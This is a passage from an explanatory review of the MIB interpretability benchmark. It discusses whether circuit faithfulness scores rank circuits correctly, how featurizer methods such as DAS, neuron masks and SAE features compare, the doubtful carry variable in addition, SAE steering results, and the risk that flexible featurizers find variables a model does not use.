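All of this assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and ten in small models with known circuits. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its full set of output probabilities with the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for one task, a correct answer). They called a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second test.

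They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that came from the same method. With replacement values taken from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% (for a learned mask) and 24.4% (for EAP-IG) of the pairs in pretrained models, and between 2.5% and 16.2% in the small models. The problem remained when they used the gap between logits, the kind of measure MIB uses, with an overall rate of 16.4% in pretrained models.

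Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to patching. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and patching changes those signals, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals. To test this, they restored some of the original signals around both circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, the result shows that altered signals can change a ranking but doesn't show that they explain every error.

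The misranked circuits were usually close in quality. In pretrained models, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. The losses were much larger when the researchers replaced values with zeros, but MIB doesn't do that. The researchers' standard for the better circuit also involves patching, so it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism. Errors of one or two answers in a hundred cast doubt on CMD differences of 0.01 or 0.02, but are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.02 and 0.49.

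A separate difficulty is that many circuits may be equally good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) copy a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through a model's edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

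Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but tests suggested that their mechanisms were similar. When the researchers added the edges found only for one group of words to a shared core, those edges helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with their own. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished between the rules.

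*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. On IOI in GPT-2, one method scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, although its top 15 components included none of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. Twelve of its choices were MLPs, which the published list of heads doesn't cover. A high CPR or a low CMD therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one.

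Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, including edges the method didn't select, can inflate the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. MIB avoids this by counting every edge a circuit keeps toward its size. They also compared EAP-IG with ACDC at the sizes of ACDC's circuits, which had roughly 3% to 12% of the edges in all but the smallest model. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. MIB's baselines don't include ACDC, and its scores give little weight to circuits this small. Which method does better may depend on the task, however. Geng and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits for IOI agreed with GPT-2 slightly more often than ACDC's circuits of the same size (98% against 95%).

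Testing on the InterpBench model partly addresses these objections. Its AUROC compares a method's edges directly with the true ones, so replacement values can't distort the final score, and a method scores lower for missing part of the circuit even when faithfulness wouldn't reveal the omission. The results also differ from the CMD ranking. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, ties with IFR at 0.71, though IFR does far worse on CMD.

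But this test uses one small model that performs one task and was trained to contain a particular circuit. It counts every edge outside that circuit as a mistake, so it can't show how well a method works when a large model has several equally good circuits. It also doesn't yet help to judge the shared task's new methods, because Arad and colleagues report no InterpBench scores for them.

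## How does the benchmark score methods that find features, and which do best?

A circuit shows which parts of a model carry out a task, but not what information those parts hold. MIB's other track tests methods that look for one piece of information, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers first hypothesise a causal model, a step-by-step account of how the language model might solve the task. Each intermediate result in that account is a causal variable. The researchers then look for features of a hidden vector that play the same role as one of the variables.

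### Swapping one variable between two inputs

For addition, the hypothesis is the method children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry 1 if they total 10 or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits make 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, they make 7, so the carry is 0. If we use the carry from 30 + 47 in 17 + 25, the hypothesis predicts an answer of 32.

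Mueller and colleagues make the same swap inside the language model. They run the model on both sums, and during the run on 17 + 25 they replace the chosen features with their values from 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, the hypothesis passes on that pair. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of pairs on which the hypothesis passes is the interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers leave out any pair containing an input that the model gets wrong without intervention.

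The swap depends on a featurizer, a function *F* that re-expresses a hidden vector *h* in new coordinates. It has to be reversible, because the edited vector must go back into the model:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*F*(*h*<sub>base</sub>), with the chosen coordinates taken from *F*(*h*<sub>other</sub>))

Suppose a hidden vector has two neurons, with values (5, 0) on one input and (0, 5) on another. The featurizer measures the vector along two perpendicular directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which gives coordinates of (3, 4) for the first input and (4, −3) for the second. Replacing only the first input's first coordinate with the second input's gives (4, 4), which converts back to neuron values of (5.6, 0.8). Both neurons have changed, but anything the model stores along the second direction stays the same.

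The input pairs have to separate variables that usually vary together. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose one question labels its options A to D and the third is right, while another labels them W to Z and the second is right. Copying the position from the other question into the first should produce B, while copying the letter should produce X.

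This track also adds a task from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL, about the country, continent and language of cities. Changing the feature that a method identifies as the continent must change the model's answer about a city's continent, but not its answers about the city's country or language.

### How each method picks its features

The simplest baseline swaps the full hidden vector. Three other methods start from existing coordinates, which can be the model's neurons, its principal components (the perpendicular directions along which its hidden vectors vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each method learns a mask, which gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to swap. Training adjusts the mask until the swaps produce the predicted answers.

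An SAE's encoder turns a hidden vector into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the number of active features. Because the rebuilt vector is never exact, Mueller and colleagues add the original input's leftover error back after each swap. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma and Llama models.

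Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own coordinates. It starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them so that swapping along them produces the predicted answers. In the example above, it would adjust them to raise the probability of 32. The researcher chooses the number of directions beforehand (16 for the carry).

Every method except the full-vector swap therefore uses the hypothesis during training. DAS uses it to build the features, while the masks use it only to choose among features built without it.

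### What the scores showed

The table shows some of the percentage accuracies that Mueller and colleagues report. Each entry gives the average over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Answer position (colours), Llama | Country, Llama | Continent, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Carry, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
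| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the best average in 19 of the track's 20 combinations of model and variable. The exception is the carry in Gemma, where every method performs at about chance. Some of DAS's leads are small. For the Mary-and-John task (IOI), the score is how far the model's preference between the two names differs from the one the hypothesis predicts, so lower is better. DAS scores 2.20 for the subject's position, against 2.22 for masked neurons.

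For some variables, a method's average score across layers is more informative than its score at the best layer. Even the crude method of swapping the full vector can reach 100% for the answer letter, because swapping it at the last layer always transfers the other input's answer. But the average also includes layers where the variable may not exist, which lowers a method's score.

The result for SAEs attracted the most attention. Masks over SAE features did worse on average than masks over plain neurons in all 16 combinations that tested both, by 1 to 14 points. On the project page, Mueller and colleagues make one exception, for the continent variable in Gemma. They base it on best-layer scores, where SAE features lead 72 to 71, but neurons lead 66 to 64 on average. In the paper, they also call SAE features the worst option apart from the full vector, but SAE features beat principal components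 in 10 of the 16 combinations.

### Is there a carry to find?

Even the best result for the carry, 65% in one layer of Llama, is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the test pairs differ in whether there is a carry but are otherwise similar, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Replacing the carry value in 17 + 75 (one) with that of 11 + 71 (zero) should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 11 + 71 also equals 82, so a method that copied the tens digit of the answer would pass too.

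The other half are random pairs, which can distinguish the carry from the tens digit. Copying the tens digit from 30 + 47, which is 77, would turn 42 into 72, while copying the carry would turn it into 32. On the random pairs, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" in Llama and conclude that the apparent carry is probably the tens digit. Copying that digit every time would score at least 50% overall.

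They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that these methods can't isolate. Work from Belinkov's group supports the first possibility. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, including Llama3-8B, on short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

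Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. These patterns make up the "bag of heuristics" that Belinkov described in his 2025 talk.

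To test whether the model relies on these patterns, the researchers set all the neurons for one pattern to zero. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on sums that did not fit. The model still got many sums right, partly because each answer depends on several patterns. Removing neurons for several of the patterns that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other patterns.

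A model that works this way doesn't need a carry. It could favour 42 for 17 + 25 because some neurons respond to sums in the forties and others to sums ending in 2. This doesn't rule out a carry, since the researchers defined the patterns themselves. They also warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time may work differently. Gemma reads them this way, so their account explains the result for Llama better than the one for Gemma.

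A low score on this track can therefore mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong. For circuits, researchers can check a method against the known answer in the InterpBench model. The features track has no equivalent, so they can't measure how often a method misses a variable that is present.

### What the SAE result does and doesn't show

MIB gives every method a variable that a researcher has already named, along with input pairs that isolate it. There seems to be little reason to use an SAE for that task. But people train SAEs largely to find concepts that nobody has thought to name, and MIB doesn't test this. For example, an SAE might have been the quickest way to discover that a model tracks "sums between 150 and 180", a concept that isn't part of the school method of addition.

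*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. SAEs were not competitive at these tasks either. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

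Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed much of this to the choice of features. Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output. For example, one early-layer feature was active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a "hair" feature in a later layer by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

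They proposed an output score to find features of the second kind. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens its direction most favours when converted directly into predictions. They amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether one of those tokens becomes likely. The score is the increase in (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*, where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, *r* is its rank and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature almost zero.

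The table shows AxBench steering scores for two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as first reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
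| SAE, repeated by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Their own unfiltered features already scored higher than Wu's, possibly because they used different instructions or because the model that rates the answers is inconsistent. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on every concept.

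Later work supports the general point about selection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the features with high enough output scores, and tuned the steering strength for each one separately. Their SAEs came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. The best way to select features remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering under any of the ranking methods tested.

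None of this overturns MIB's finding that SAE features did worse than neurons. AxBench began with labels based on what activates a feature, but MIB trains its masks on how the output changes when features are changed, so poor labels can't explain its result.

### Can a featurizer be too flexible?

In the 2025 shared task, Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other uses only a simple non-linear function. Arad and colleagues report that the simpler version raised average accuracy on Llama's city attributes from 75 to 84 for continent, 58 to 70 for country and 63 to 72 for language. The version with the network scored almost the same. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53, against 54 for plain DAS, and the team submitted no result for the other version.

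Gains from more flexible methods are hard to interpret. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the featurizer is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task. The proof's main further conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors and that every answer can be reached from every layer.

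For example, a featurizer that can identify the original sum from the hidden vector can calculate the carry itself and store it as a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse function can return a hidden vector that makes the model give the predicted answer. The hypothesis then passes every test, even if the model never calculates a carry.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested whether models solving IOI represent the order of the names. With a flexible featurizer, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the featurizer scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training. Linear featurizers, the kind DAS uses, followed the model's ability more closely, but they too sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

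Probes have long had this problem, and switching to interventions did not remove it. Arad and colleagues make the same comparison in their report on the shared task, accept the objection, and say that more controls are needed to show that a featurizer has found a variable the model uses.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest two such controls. Researchers could run the same featurizer on a model with random weights, where a high score would be a warning. They could also test it on new material, since the flexible featurizer did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. The shared-task report gives no results from a model with random weights. The simpler extension didn't improve the score on the carry, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the extension can't produce just any variable a researcher asks for.

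### The authors' own methods

Methods devised by MIB's authors lead both tracks. Belinkov helped devise EAP-IG, and Atticus Geiger, one of the benchmark's two equal first authors, led the work that introduced DAS. Geiger is also an author of AxBench, so the two benchmarks' findings on SAEs are not fully independent. In the shared task, the organisers Dana Arad and Belinkov also co-wrote the edge-selection entry. However, the authors' interests are mixed, since Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also wrote the defence of SAEs.

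Outsiders can challenge these results through the open leaderboard and its private test set, and Hirlimann and colleagues have beaten DAS on the city attributes. But the benchmark's creators still chose the tasks, hypotheses and scores, and DAS trains its features to do well on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses to evaluate them.
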